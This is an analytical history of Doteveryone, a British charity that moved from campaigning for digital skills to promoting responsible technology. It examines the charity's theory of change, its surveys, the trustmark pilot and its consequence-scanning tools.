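# Doteveryone's theory of change: from digital inclusion to responsible technology

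## What did Doteveryone first set out to change?

Doteveryone was a British charity and think tank concerned with the effects of the internet and digital technology on society. Martha Lane Fox, co-founder of the travel website Lastminute.com, proposed it in a televised lecture in March 2015, and it closed in 2020. It first aimed to make Britain more skilled at using the internet than any other country. From 2017 it concentrated on "responsible technology", its term for technology that serves individuals and the public, guards against harm and offers its users a fair exchange.

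An organisation's theory of change is its account of how its activities will lead to the result it wants, including the assumptions it makes. If a charity teaches pensioners to use email so that they will be less lonely, its theory assumes that they will keep using email after the lessons stop and that they have somebody to write to. A lever is a point at which an organisation tries to cause change, such as company practice, regulation or public pressure. Vogel, Wood and Aston observe in *Countering Misunderstanding and Misuses of Theories of Change* (2026) that the use of theories of change is growing, but so are doubts about their value, partly because organisations misunderstand or misuse them. Lane Fox set out a problem, a list of priorities and the levers she wanted in her lecture, though she did not use the phrase "theory of change".

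### Race Online 2012 and Go ON UK

Doteveryone took its first goal, and eventually its legal identity, from two earlier bodies that Lane Fox led. She ran one of them, Race Online 2012, as the government's UK Digital Champion. It was a campaign to get people onto the internet by the end of 2012, the year of the London Olympics. Its *Manifesto for a Networked Nation*, dated July 2010, counted 10 million adults who had never used the internet, four million of them among the country's most disadvantaged. The manifesto said Britain should be among "the first places in the world where everyone can use the web". It gave three reasons why people stayed offline: motivation, access and skills. Motivation was the most common, as 59% saw no reason to go online, while almost a quarter said they lacked the skills and 14% cited cost.

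Go ON UK replaced the campaign in April 2012, with a wider remit that covered small businesses and charities as well as individuals. Age UK, the BBC, the Big Lottery Fund, E.ON, Lloyds Banking Group, the Post Office and TalkTalk founded it and agreed to cover its core costs for three years. In the launch release, TalkTalk's *UK Digital Champion, Martha Lane Fox launches new partnership, Go ON UK*, Lane Fox described a vision "to make the UK the world's most digitally capable nation". The Government Digital Service's *Race Online 2012 hands the baton to Go ON UK* (2012) gave a slightly more modest goal, "one of the world's most digitally capable nations". Two years later, the same service's *Introducing the Digital Inclusion Delivery Board* (2014) reported the goal as "the world's most digitally skilled nation". In the 2015 lecture, the goal was "the most digital nation on the planet".

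Lane Fox does not seem to have used the phrase "most digitally literate" herself, though it is a natural paraphrase of all this. It appears in neither the launch release nor the lecture. The closest wording is in the announcement by EE, a partner company, that it was joining Go ON UK, which it called a "digital literacy charity".

None of these phrases came with a way to measure whether Britain had succeeded. At the launch of Go ON UK, Lane Fox said that the country already led the world on most indicators of digital capability, so the main concern was presumably the people and small organisations that were missing out, rather than the ranking. It was also hard to tell how much of the progress in getting people online was due to the campaigns. Lane Fox credited Race Online with helping more than two million people get more out of life online, and the number of adults who had never used the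 internet fell from 10 million to 8.2 million in two years. ISPreview, a broadband news site, thought the fall probably wasn't much more than the ordinary growth in internet use would have produced.

### The Dimbleby Lecture as a plan for change

In *Dot Everyone*, her lecture for the BBC's annual Dimbleby series, Lane Fox (2015) called for a new national institution. She argued that the internet had always been a dialogue between private and public interests, and that the public side had become too weak. She set three priorities for the new institution.

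The first aim was to improve understanding of the internet "at all levels of our society". This included the 10 million adults who could not search, communicate or buy things safely online, but Martha Lane Fox spent at least as long discussing people with power. She said that ministers feared technology because they did not understand it, and that only four executives on the boards of Britain's 100 largest listed companies were digital specialists. She also said that journalists failed to challenge either group with hard questions.

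The second priority was women in technology. Women made up 14% of the sector, compared with 24% of the House of Lords, and Lane Fox thought this shortage made products worse. Apple had released a health app that could not track periods, and social networks had been slow to deal with the abuse of women. She wanted Britain to become the best place in the world to be a female technologist, and suggested free training for every unemployed woman.

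The third was the set of ethical questions the internet raised, such as whether children needed different rights online and who would make sure that "smart cities" served the public as well as private profit. She said Google and Facebook were deciding the answers because institutions and legislators lacked the expertise. She proposed frameworks for the online world that might one day be as respected as the rule of law. Ethics was therefore part of the plan from the first evening, and Doteveryone's later turn to responsible technology was partly a change of emphasis.

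To do this, the body would have "hard levers" and "soft levers". The hard levers would come from a government mandate. Lane Fox's two examples were barring any company from government contracts unless its whole workforce had digital skills, and making a digital course compulsory for parliamentarians and civil servants. The soft levers were reports and, above all, prototypes, since showing people a better service would persuade them faster than describing one. Her model was Buurtzorg, a Dutch community nursing organisation with 7,000 frontline nurses and only 30 back-office staff. Academics had suggested that a similar arrangement could save Britain about £6 billion a year, and she wanted the new body to build and test a British version.

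She set a target of 50 significant projects in ten years, followed by a "brutal" assessment. She said the body did not need to last for ever and would probably need to make itself redundant. Money could come from existing public funds, from large technology companies that paid little tax on their British profits, or partly from crowdfunding.

This theory of change is uneven. Both hard levers served the first priority. For the third, where the opposing interests were strongest, Lane Fox could offer frameworks and expertise but had no power to make companies follow them. She also assumed, without arguing for it, that leaders who understood the internet would use that understanding in the public interest, though a minister can understand data collection well and still want more of it.

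### Early objections

Richard Sambrook, in *Dot Everyone*, called the case for a public institution compelling, but Donald Clark, an e-learning entrepreneur, thought the lecture was a wasted opportunity. In *Martha Lane Fox's Dimbleby idea*, Clark (2015) argued that the British turn to an institution whenever they are stuck, and that institutions predictably spend their budget on staff and a London office, run out of their first funding, and then make survival their purpose. He thought national regulation was the wrong focus because the internet has no borders. Nobody would oppose getting more women into technology, he said, but he could not identify a problem that it solved. He also said that Lane Fox had achieved little with considerable funding the last time.

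Lane Fox anticipated part of Clark's criticism in her lecture. She said she was no fan of institutions, and a body that expects to make itself redundant is at least an attempt to avoid the decline he described. Her examples of the health app and online abuse address his question about women, whether or not they are sufficient. She said much less about borders. She hoped other countries would come to respect British frameworks but did not explain why a company in California would.

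Sue Watling, who wrote about digital exclusion on a University of Lincoln blog, supported the cause and signed the petition for the new body. But in *Changing discourse of digital exclusion, Martha Lane Fox and the Dimbleby Lecture*, she objected that campaigners had redefined exclusion as a shortage of skills. Race Online had at least acknowledged that some people had no connection, and its manifesto had recommended making internet access as easy and affordable as water or electricity. Go ON UK's vision covered only skills. Watling thought this made the debate "personal rather than political", because it focused on what individuals lacked rather than on affordable broadband, which is a matter for companies and government.

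Watling's objection that the lecture did not cover exclusion through lack of access is mostly right but overstated. Lane Fox complained that Britain still did not have superfast broadband for everyone, and urged journalists to ask why. However, her complaint was about speed and coverage, and she did not address people who could not afford a connection.

Watling read the lecture as a call to de-commercialise the internet, much as The Independent did in its headline *Free the internet from commercial interests, says Martha Lane Fox* (2015). Her other doubt was that this call came too late, because people already loved the convenience that companies such as Amazon gave them. Lane Fox had asked only for a stronger public side to balance the commercial one. Yet she had also said that internet businesses had become monopolies "at breakneck speed", and none of her three priorities would have directly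 reduced a monopoly's power.

### From public institution to charity

The petition called on the next prime minister to start building the institution, but no government did. By July 2015 Lane Fox was building it herself. Her update to signatories, *Great news! It's all systems go* (2015), described a small team with "no grand office" that ran short projects and raised its own money. In *3 years on and lots has happened* (2018), she thanked the recipient and 10,614 other signatories and told them that the public institution they had called for "actually exists". The same message described Doteveryone as a charity that depended on its partners' financial support, whereas in the lecture she had described a body "given its power by government".

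Doteveryone named Google, BT, the BBC and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, as its primary partners, and stated that their money would not influence the framing or outcomes of its work. In the lecture, Lane Fox had wanted technology companies to pay through something close to a tax. A voluntary grant is easier to withdraw, and one of the donors was a company whose dominance of the ethical debate had been a reason for founding Doteveryone.

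Go ON UK merged with Doteveryone in April 2016, according to Age UK London's *Past Projects* page, but official records make this look more like a renaming. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Governance DOTEVERYONE*, lists a single charity, registered in April 2012, with Go ON UK as its previous name and Race Online 2012 as a working name. Companies House's *Company Overview for DOTEVERYONE* shows that the company behind the charity dates from 2009 and took the name Doteveryone only in October 2017. So the new think tank operated within the old skills charity and took over its programmes. In October 2016, Lane Fox announced in *A new CEO for Doteveryone* that the team had narrowed its objectives to a few core projects and that Rachel Coldicutt would take over as chief executive.

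Doteveryone had no power to compel anyone, so it had to persuade people who did, or make something useful enough that they would adopt it by choice. Its plan shrank considerably as a result: instead of the compulsory course for parliamentarians, the timeline in *Five years fighting for better tech for everyone* (2020) lists a project that put four digital mentors in MPs' offices for two months. The timeline includes little work on the second priority, just 12 grants of up to £500 to help technology events include people they often excluded, and later an anthology of feminist science fiction.

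### The inherited skills programme

The largest piece of work that came with the merger was on basic digital skills, the ability to do everyday online tasks such as searching, communicating and buying. Doteveryone's *We're handing our Basic Digital Skills work to the Tech Partnership* (2017) lists its parts: a national framework defining the skills, an annual survey of how many people had them, a "heatmap" of where digital exclusion was most likely, and a year of training in the London boroughs of Croydon and Lewisham. Helen Milner, a digital inclusion campaigner, reported that Lloyds Banking Group used the five-skill measure in its 2017 index of consumers' digital abilities, which suggests the framework caught on outside Doteveryone.

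The reasoning was mainly economic. In *Government recognises importance of digital skills*, Rachel Neaman (2016) wrote that 12.6 million adults lacked digital skills, half of them under 65, when an estimated 90% of new jobs required them. She had led Go ON UK, which commissioned a study with the Tinder Foundation. The study found that giving every adult the skills and a simple device would cost £1.65 billion and bring a net benefit of £14.3 billion over ten years. Neaman described this as almost £10 back for every £1 spent, which is right if the benefit is counted before subtracting the cost. The calculation assumes that training works and that people use what they learn, and the two boroughs were a chance to test both assumptions.

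Go ON Croydon began in November 2015 as a 12-month pilot. Volunteers called digital champions helped people in "digital zones", which were places with free computers, including council offices, community centres and two bank branches. Lewisham followed in February 2016 with 30 weeks of pop-up sessions. Doteveryone says it helped train more than 6,300 residents across the two boroughs. Croydon Council's *Online skills drive helps thousands in one year* puts the number of people helped directly in Croydon at nearly 3,000.

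The council also said that about 30,000 people had gained new online skills, and that the share of residents with basic skills had risen from 70% to 79% in a year, according to research that Lloyds commissioned. Both figures may come from the same finding. Lane Fox had said at the launch that 85,000 people in Croydon lacked the skills. If they were the 30% without basic skills, a rise of nine percentage points would be about 25,000 people, which is close to the council's 30,000. The rise also does not show what effect the project had, because the council gave no figure for a similar borough without such a project.

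Neaman concluded from the pilots that face-to-face, one-to-one help was by far the most effective method for beginners, but that it took time and money, which were hard for a small charity to provide. The 6,300 people trained were one in every 2,000 of the 12.6 million, so the local work could make a national difference only if others copied it. That had been the intention from the start, and *Martha Lane Fox charity launches Go ON Croydon*, the council's announcement, quotes Lane Fox on "one small step for Croydon, one giant leap for the UK". Expanding nationally would need the budgets of government and large employers, and at the end of March 2017 Doteveryone handed the programme to the Tech Partnership, a network of employers.

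## Why did it move from digital skills to responsible technology?

Doteveryone announced the handover on 14 February 2017 because, it said, the need for basic digital skills was "now widely recognised". Two weeks later, as the government was publishing a digital strategy, Doteveryone's new chief executive, Rachel Coldicutt, complained in *A digital strategy for everyone?* (2017) that ministers had concentrated on skills and business. She thought people should also understand how technology affects their lives and how to protect their privacy, safety and rights. Doteveryone started writing about responsible technology in April, published a draft list of what it might involve in May, and argued in July that "skills are not enough". On 7 September Lane Fox opened a House of Lords debate on "digital understanding", the charity's term for knowing how technology affects one's life and being able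 to question and shape it.

The decision to change probably came with Doteveryone's new management, in the winter of 2016–17. Cassie Robinson, who joined the staff full time in late 2016, wrote in Doteveryone's *Fighting for a fairer society* that the organisation was then finding a new chief executive, a new managing director and "a new sense of purpose". The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge, broke in March 2018, a year after the handover. People were already worried about Facebook and elections before then, and in her Lords speech Lane Fox mentioned the political adverts that Russian trolls had bought during the American election, which Facebook had disclosed that morning.

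### Recognised, but not solved

The handover announcement opened with the fact that more than 12 million British adults lacked basic digital skills. "Widely recognised" fairly described the politics, since the strategy Coldicutt criticised was largely about skills, but it didn't convey how much of the problem remained. Milner (2017), in *The biggest news of the week…*, reported a month later that the number had fallen from 12.6 million to 11.5 million, which she called great news but "still a considerable amount of people". If the number kept falling by 1.1 million a year, it would take another ten years to reach zero, and the last few million would presumably be the hardest to teach.

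By September Doteveryone was using a more optimistic figure. *This is digital understanding* said that 91% of the population had "some basic digital skills", and Lane Fox told the Lords that 91% had "the ability to use the internet". This figure and the earlier one of 11.5 million, roughly a fifth of all adults, can both be true, because somebody who can search but not fill in a form has some skills and lacks others. The 91% may be everyone except the 9% who, by official figures quoted in the debate, had never been online. But Doteveryone had designed the five-skill measure that produced the 11.5 million, and it chose the looser test when it wanted to show that the country was ready for something more advanced.

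The choice of successor turned out badly too. On 4 October 2017, six months after taking over the programme, the Tech Partnership announced that it would close the following September. WiredGov's *The Tech Partnership to Cease Operations in September 2018* (2017) attributes the closure to changes in government skills policy, which Doteveryone could hardly have controlled. But there were warning signs in the Tech Partnership's finances. In the year that ended on the day of the handover, its income dropped from £7.15 million to £2.45 million and it spent about £1 million more than it received, according to the Charity Commission's *THE TECH PARTNERSHIP* entry.

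Doteveryone had a better reason to move, since a small charity could not afford to teach beginners on a national scale. This argument was about where its work would do most good, and it held even if as many people as before needed teaching. Lane Fox did not think the need had shrunk, and said in a New Statesman interview from about this time that there was still "a crisis in this country" of people who could not afford the internet or did not know how to use it.

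### From using to questioning

Doteveryone began its new argument by distinguishing digital skills from digital understanding. Skills let a person perform a task, while understanding also covers the reasons for the task, its consequences and its context. For example, Doteveryone said that people with skills can go on Facebook and shop on Amazon, while people with understanding know how Facebook collects data about them and that they have consumer rights online.

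Doteveryone had evidence of this kind of gap before it did any surveys. It pointed out that 97% of British internet users had used a search engine, yet only half could tell the search results from the adverts, and about a third made no checks before entering financial details on a website. It is hard to call those people fully equipped. In the Lords, Lane Fox argued that skills are "tangible and teachable", whereas understanding is a lifelong process that differs for each person. The distinction is real, even if spotting an advert could itself be taught as a skill, but it also makes understanding much harder for a charity to deliver or measure.

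The two examples also differ more than Doteveryone acknowledged, because understanding is useful when people have a right or an alternative to go with it. A shopper who learns that she can return a faulty kettle can do so because Parliament has given her that right and Amazon has to respect it. A Facebook user who learns how the company collects his data gains much less. He can change a few settings or leave, and he probably won't leave if all his friends are on Facebook.

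Doteveryone's own research suggested the same thing. In July 2017 it and BritainThinks, a research company, held focus groups with 32 people from Leeds and Watford, some online and some face to face. The participants were very positive about the internet in general, but almost all felt "spied upon". Doteveryone's *Moving beyond digital skills to digital understanding* quotes a man from Leeds who said he was uncomfortable with companies collecting his information, but that it was "just something that is part of life". A woman from Watford said she expected it because it was how the companies made their money, and added, "you shouldn't just accept it but you do".

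Doteveryone used these remarks to argue for more understanding, but the woman from Watford already knew what companies were doing and why, and she disliked it. She had no way to stop it. Part of the problem was practical, since she said people didn't know "how to turn it off", and somebody could have taught her the settings. But she also lacked power, which explanation could not have given her.

Doteveryone wrote that people needed to "know and use their power", and that the "rules-based framework" the government had promised in its planned Digital Charter would be meaningless unless people could use it to demand change. On this view, rules and public understanding depend on each other, because people need both rules to invoke and enough understanding to invoke them. The position is reasonable, but it leaves open which should come first and who would start.

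The last step was to change the products themselves, and Doteveryone had reached it months earlier. In April, Miller (2017) wrote in *What is responsible technology, anyway?* that shoppers could choose Fairtrade coffee or dolphin-free tuna but had no equivalent for an app. She also saw that copying Fairtrade might fail because the most common digital products were effectively monopolies, so "I can't choose between an unethical and ethical version of Facebook or Google". Shoppers also have at least a rough idea of how tuna reaches the plate, while hardly anybody knows where an app sends their information.

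*Exploring what "responsible technology" means* (2017), Doteveryone's draft list of ten areas, places nearly all the duties on the people who make, run and invest in technology. These duties include fair pay throughout the supply chain, planning for unintended consequences, and support for customers if the business fails. One of the ten areas, "understandability", reverses the July argument by making the company responsible for clarifying a service if people cannot follow what it does with their data. The sequence from skills to understanding to power to products describes the logic of the change, not the order of events. Doteveryone was working on products and public understanding at the same time, and Robinson had complained in May, before the charity held its focus groups, that there was "far too much pressure on us to adapt as individuals".

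### The Lords debate

Lane Fox's speech, recorded in Hansard's *Thursday 7th September 2017* (2017), was less critical of technology companies than one might expect. She criticised monopoly platforms, low pay for Amazon's delivery drivers and emotionally manipulative adverts. But she said that the technology giants "only created some of the hollow vessels", and that users had filled them by clicking, sharing and choosing convenience. She asked for a network of public organisations to build the nation's understanding, welcomed the Digital Charter, and hoped that countries might one day agree on something like a Geneva Convention for the web. She insisted that basic skills and broadband still mattered alongside this wider understanding.

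The best objection came from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who agreed that digital literacy was valuable but compared the internet with the early days of printing. Readers today can judge the printed word because there are laws on defamation and copyright and publishers have to identify themselves, not because each reader became better at reading. She said that putting the whole burden on individuals "would be to overlook where the deeper need for change lies". She also acknowledged that national laws would not be enough on their own, and that agreement on standards would be hard to reach while there were "vast rewards" for breaking them.

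Other peers wanted to talk about digital inclusion, which Doteveryone had just handed over. Dido Harding, one of its trustees, proposed to "park" basic skills because others had covered them so well. Jim Knight, patron of the Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity, reminded the House that more than 10 million people lacked skills and confidence, and that they were most likely to be older, poorer and disabled. Lord Storey said that "all the understanding in the world" was no use to somebody who could not afford a computer. Two peers from rural Norfolk complained at length about their broadband, which the minister had measured at 0.3 megabits per second while staying with one of them.

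Doteveryone's *Highlights from the House of Lords digital understanding debate* counted 34 speakers, more than half of whom mentioned education and training. Even the Lords Library's briefing for the debate was titled *Digital Skills in the United Kingdom* (2017). The distinction between skills and understanding was clearly not yet familiar, although several peers, including Lord Giddens, adopted it enthusiastically. The minister, Lord Ashton, replied with plans the government already had: the charter, a data protection bill and a new body on the ethical use of data.

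### What the 2018 surveys found

Doteveryone had said in September that very little was known about how British people felt about the internet, and in December 2017 it commissioned BritainThinks to survey them, with funding from the BBC. BritainThinks surveyed 2,038 people online and another 500 by telephone. The telephone sample included only people who used the internet once a week at most. BritainThinks weighted the results to match the British adult population by age, gender and region. Both groups answered general questions about their attitudes, but only the online group answered detailed questions about use and understanding.

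Doteveryone published the first report, on attitudes, in February 2018 as *People, Power and Technology*. Its best-known finding was that 50% said the internet had made life a lot better for people like themselves, while only 12% said it had had a very positive effect on society. That comparison uses only the strongest positive answer to each question. With the milder positive answers included, 82% thought the internet had made life better for people like them and 56% thought it had been good for society, while 20% thought it had been bad for society. The gap is still large, at 26 percentage points, but a majority gave a positive answer to each question.

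Pew Research Center's *Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good for Society* reports a similar gap in the United States, which suggests that Doteveryone's result was not a quirk of its questions. In a January 2018 survey, 88% of American internet users said the internet had been mostly good for them, and 70% said it had been mostly good for society.

Many people also felt they had little say. Some 47% said they had no choice but to sign up to online services even when they had concerns, and 43% said there was no point reading terms and conditions because companies would do what they wanted anyway. When asked who should enforce rules on fair treatment, 66% named government, 61% the companies and 60% an independent body (people could choose more than one). However, 46% disliked companies collecting their information but thought the services' quality and convenience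 made it worthwhile. Doteveryone presented this as a sign of powerlessness, though some people may have been content with the trade.

Miller, Coldicutt and Kitcher (2018), in *People, Power and Technology*, the second report, turned to understanding and identified five "blindspots":

- 45% did not know that what they typed into websites and social media could help to target adverts.
- 83% did not know that companies could collect information that other people had shared about them.
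- 62% did not realise that their social networks could affect the news they saw.
- 47% had not noticed prices changing when they repeated a search.
- 24% did not know how technology companies made money.

The figure on prices is weaker than the others, because people who haven't noticed a price change may not have faced one. Miller and colleagues cited only "some reporting" that browsing history could push up prices.

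Doteveryone also sorted people into three levels, from "aware" through "discovering" to "questioning". In their personal lives, 6% reached the top level, compared with 3% as workers, 1% as members of society and 0% as consumers. For consumers, the top level included knowing which organisation to turn to with a problem and using several sources to check that a company was legitimate. Some of the 2,000 internet users had surely done that, so the scoring was presumably stricter than the description, and the low figures partly reflect where Doteveryone set the threshold.

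The surveys were good evidence that many users did not know how online services worked. They could not show that understanding was a better cause to take up than skills, because the people with the fewest skills never got the detailed questions. Doteveryone also did not publish, in either report, whether people who understood more felt less powerless, which was the assumption it most needed to test. It had already chosen its direction by then, and the surveys gave it figures to persuade other people. It had been looking for companies to try out ethical standards since April 2017, and by September it was exploring a trustmark, a label showing that a product met a standard.

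They may still have changed its emphasis. In September 2017 Lane Fox had told users that they shared the blame. In April 2018 Miller and colleagues declined to blame the public, and wrote that responsibility lay "primarily with industry" to make products understandable and with government to set standards. Their appendix still had three pages of tips for individuals, such as installing a tracking blocker, but they conceded that most people were in no position to set the digital agenda. O'Neill had made a similar point in the Lords.

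The Good Things Foundation was still teaching the people Doteveryone had left behind, yet its director of digital social inclusion, Adam Micklethwaite, spoke at the launch of the second report. In *People, Power and Tech*, he called it a "landmark report" that came at exactly the right time, with public attention on Facebook. But he repeatedly returned to the 5 million people who were offline and the 11 million with low skills, who were "arguably more susceptible" to the risks Doteveryone described. He wanted inclusion programmes to teach understanding alongside skills. On that view, there was no need to move from teaching skills to teaching understanding, and a beginner's course in a library was a good place to explain how Facebook makes money.

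### Four statements of the mission

Doteveryone described itself differently as its argument changed. The table's 2015 wording comes from the lecture and from Lane Fox's July update to the people who had signed her petition. The 2017 wording survives in the Charity Commission's *Charity overview DOTEVERYONE*. The 2018 wording combines Lane Fox's message to the same signatories with a conference talk by two staff members (Brown and Bar-Shany, 2018, *Making responsible tech the new normal*). The 2020 wording comes from a copy in the Datasphere Initiative's *Doteveryone* entry.

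| Year | Aim | Who is to act | Who is to benefit | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "champion the non-commercial, universal aspects of the internet" | A new national institution | Britain as a whole | Britain becomes "the most digital nation on the planet" |
| 2017 | "fighting for a fairer internet" | People who understand the internet | Society as well as the economy | Everyone can understand the internet and help to shape it |
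| 2018 | "champion responsible technology for the good of everyone in society" | Industry, government and civil society together | Everyone in society | Mainstream products do not knowingly deepen inequalities or create new ones |
| 2020 | "better tech, for everyone" | Businesses that build technology and policymakers who set the terms | "people, communities and planet" | Responsible technology is "the new normal" |

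In 2017, Doteveryone intended members of the public to shape the internet themselves. By 2020, it expected businesses and policymakers to do that work and the public only to benefit from it. The change follows from what Doteveryone had learned about the public's resignation, but it is odd for a charity whose founder wrote in 2018 that everyone must have "a say in shaping the future of technology".

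Lane Fox told her signatories in 2018 that the work on responsible technology was achieving the "original ambition". That is true of the ethical questions in her lecture, but the national goal had disappeared, and none of the three later statements mentions getting people online. Success also became harder to recognise, because one can compare countries by how many of their people use the internet, but nobody had said how much responsible technology would make it "normal". The 2018 test of not "knowingly" deepening inequality is easier to apply, but a company could pass it by never looking for the harm it did.

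## How was each of its levers supposed to work?

Cassie Robinson, Doteveryone's strategic design director, gave the fullest account of the charity's strategy in its May 2018 piece *Designing systemically for change in an emerging field of tech ethics*. She named three levers: "policy and Whitehall", industry, and "people power". She thought the charity had to work on all three because the problems were connected, and that it could not do this alone. She was wary of grand talk about "system change" and asked how many projects anyone could cite as examples.

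By September 2019 Doteveryone had restated the levers as a goal. In *Why we haven't made a trustmark for technology*, Laura James wrote that responsible technology had to become "standard practice for business, baked into policymaking and expected by society". Doteveryone did not list the assumptions behind each lever, but its projects imply the ones in the last column below.

| Lever | Who was to act | What they would do | Expected effect | Assumption |
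|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Ministers, Parliament and regulators | Strengthen regulators and give people a way to complain | Companies answer for the harm they cause | Government will pay for this and use its powers |
| Industry | The people who design and build products | Think about a product's effects while they can still change it | Fewer harmful products | Teams that foresee harm are free to prevent it |
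| People power | Users, charities and consumer groups | Demand better products, together where possible | Pressure on companies and politicians | People have the time to act and an effective way to do it |

### A Fairtrade mark for apps

Doteveryone first tried to change companies through their customers. In 2017, its *A trustworthy tech mark* described a voluntary label that any company could put on a digital product if it published evidence of how the product met ten aspects of responsible technology. Doteveryone had drafted the ten aspects that May: business model and ownership, working conditions, fair reward for people's data and labour, effect on society, unintended consequences, maintenance, understandability, best practice, usability, and context.

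The evidence would go into a public online repository. It might include contracts, test results and explanations of a company's choices, and anyone could reuse it. Shoppers would not have to read the documents themselves. A shop could use them to stock only connected home devices that would keep working for at least three years, for example, and somebody could build an app store that excluded apps showing adverts to children.

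Most labels rest on a detailed technical standard, but a standard for thermostats wouldn't work for dating apps, so Doteveryone would have needed dozens of them. People at an event it held with the Co-op talked about technology in terms of values instead. Doteveryone's *Trustworthy tech* reports that they objected to Uber's employment practices and Google's tax deals, and admired Wikipedia for sharing knowledge. Doteveryone therefore wanted a "softer specification" under which each company would show how it put such values into practice.

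Doteveryone also hoped to avoid paying for inspectors. Anyone could challenge a company's evidence in public, and an "honour system" would be enough while the mark was new. This assumed that somebody would look up the evidence behind most uses of the mark, which is plausible for a famous product, but an obscure app might go unchecked for years.

### What the pilot found

Doteveryone tested the idea on companies between September and December 2017. Its *Trustworthy Tech Partners 2017 Handbook* (2017) asked them to spend two to six hours a week for eight weeks documenting how they dealt with each of the ten aspects. Doteveryone's *Celebrating our first Trustworthy Tech Partners* lists nine teams, though its report on the findings, *Exploring a Trustworthy Tech System* (2018), gives the number as seven start-ups. The participants ranged from Yoti, a digital identity company where 10 or 15 people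 helped with the answers, to Club Soda, which helps people drink less and had a team of two.

The companies completed 76% of the core tasks, and four of the seven had changed something or said they would. This is encouraging, but the firms were few and already had a social purpose, and it is easy to promise a change at the end of a friendly programme without making it.

Doteveryone's notes on each company show how hard it would have been to award the mark. Kinsu sold insurance through an app, and Doteveryone had no information on how it decided whom to cover or what to charge. Doteveryone said that checking those decisions for bias would need "a different type of audit". An insurance app might therefore have earned the mark without anybody knowing whether its prices were fair, which is probably what a customer would most want to know. Yoti could not publish some of its security arrangements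 without helping attackers. Famiio, a childcare marketplace, had not launched yet, so Doteveryone couldn't verify its claims about its data.

James later explained why Doteveryone stopped. A full trustmark needed years of investment, a brand that shoppers trusted and "a big, weighty organisation" to enforce it. Small companies had found providing evidence the hardest part, because it was extra work and sometimes commercially sensitive. Many earlier labels, especially for privacy, had achieved little. She also said that products were too varied and changed too quickly for one checklist, but Doteveryone had known that in 2017 and had designed the values-based mark to avoid this problem. The pilot's main new findings were the burden of producing evidence and the "surprising result" that the exercises themselves helped companies find ways to improve.

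Her other reason was that customers were not yet putting much pressure on companies. The pilot involved only companies, so the best evidence for this comes from another Doteveryone prototype, a comparison site called Check Your Tech. *Want to make more ethical tech choices* reports that Doteveryone questioned 62 people on Twitter. Nine in ten had bought products with an ethical certificate, even at a higher price, but nine in ten also used technology they knew had a bad or mixed reputation. One participant in the research had been punched by an Uber driver and still used Uber "because it's the easiest". Most of the 62 said they would find a trustmark useful, but their habits suggest they would often have ignored it.

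Doteveryone was probably right to stop work on the mark. But the mark would have let outsiders see what a company was doing and challenge it, while the tools that replaced it were for companies to use on themselves.

### Three Cs

By April 2018 Doteveryone had cut its ten aspects to three. It dropped pay, governance and other general business matters because existing schemes such as B Corp, which certifies companies on their social and environmental record, already covered them. Doteveryone's *Introducing the three Cs of Responsible Technology* (2018) assumes that "the business, in wider terms" is already responsible. The narrower model was much easier to use, but it left out complaints such as Lane Fox's about the pay of Amazon's drivers, since a company could apply it carefully to its app and still treat its couriers badly.

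The three Cs were at first context, contribution and continuity, which meant keeping a product safe, reliable and usable for "messy human lives". After more testing, Doteveryone replaced continuity with consequences. Doteveryone's *A model to help tech companies make responsible technology a reality* (2018) defines the final three:

- **Context** is the world around the product. The same person may meet it as an individual, a consumer, a worker and a member of society, and may want different things from it in each role.
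- **Consequences** are the effects, good or bad, that go beyond what the product is meant to do.
- **Contribution** is what people put into a product and get out of it. Many users pay with their data or with unnoticed work, such as the "I'm not a robot" tests that help to train Google's systems, and a responsible company tells them so and gives them a choice.

Doteveryone also listed five causes of unintended consequences. A product can displace jobs or public services, people can use it in ways its makers never planned, and it can change social norms even when people use it as intended. Weak security or support can let others exploit it, a cause that retains part of the earlier idea of "continuity". Users who don't understand how the product works may feel cheated when they find out.

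### Consequence scanning, step by step

Doteveryone turned the model into TechTransformed, a set of free tools with two main methods. "Product principles" helped a company build products in line with its mission and values. "Consequence scanning" was a workshop in which a team listed the effects of what it was building. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* recommends holding the workshop when the team first thinks of a product, when it plans future versions, and when it designs a new feature. *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop*, a training guide from the business software company Salesforce, divides the session into an "ideation" phase for finding consequences and an "action" phase for dealing with them.

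A team designing an app that lets parents at a primary school share lifts, for example, would begin by asking what its intended and unintended consequences are. The app is intended to reduce the number of cars at the school gate and save parents time. Parents may also make friends, which nobody had planned. But the app will show where particular children wait each morning, and a father whom a court has barred from seeing his daughter could use it to find her. If the app is very popular, the local bus may lose its passengers and the council may cut the route, which would hurt families without a car.

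Next the team asks which positive consequences to focus on. It chooses fewer cars and decides that the app should list lifts for three or more children first.

Then it asks which consequences it wants to mitigate. It can hide each pick-up point from everyone but the driver, and ask the school to confirm who belongs to each family. It can't decide the future of the bus, but it can warn the council. A British government design team that tried the method similarly concluded in *Consequence scanning* (2023) that it could not eliminate every risk of its own product but could influence some.

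Finally, the team writes down its answers, assigns each action to a named person and adds it to the backlog, the list of work that developers choose from. This last step matters most because a concern is easier to forget when nobody is responsible for acting on it.

The method works best when the company has overlooked a harm, as with the pick-up points. Suppose instead that the company plans to make its money by selling information about families' routines to advertisers. A developer can raise this in the workshop, but her managers decide whether it is a consequence they "want to mitigate", and the company doesn't have to show its answers to anyone outside.

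### What tech workers wanted

Doteveryone commissioned a survey of the people who would use such tools. Ipsos MORI questioned 1,010 British tech workers online between 25 February and 6 March 2019, using the government's definition of digital, data and technology roles to select them. Miller and colleagues published the results that May as *The Tech Workers' View*. Of those surveyed, 28% said they had seen a decision about a technology at work that they felt could harm people or society, as did 59% of those who worked on AI.

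Of the 287 people who had seen such a decision, 53 (18%) said they had left their company as a result, or about 5% of the whole sample. The report combined this finding with an estimate that each departure costs a company £30,000 to make a business case. But the question had no time limit, so the 5% covers whole careers, and an employer would lose far fewer people in any one year. The figure also relies on people's own accounts of why they left, and people often leave a job for several reasons.

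Of the workers surveyed, 78% said they would like practical methods, workshops and resources to help them consider the consequences of their work. They did lack such support, and relied mainly on their own moral compass, conversations with colleagues and internet searches. But Doteveryone had switched to tools a year before the survey, and workers could say they wanted a workshop without committing to attend one. They also said anticipating consequences was the lowest priority in their jobs, which suggests they lacked time as well as methods.

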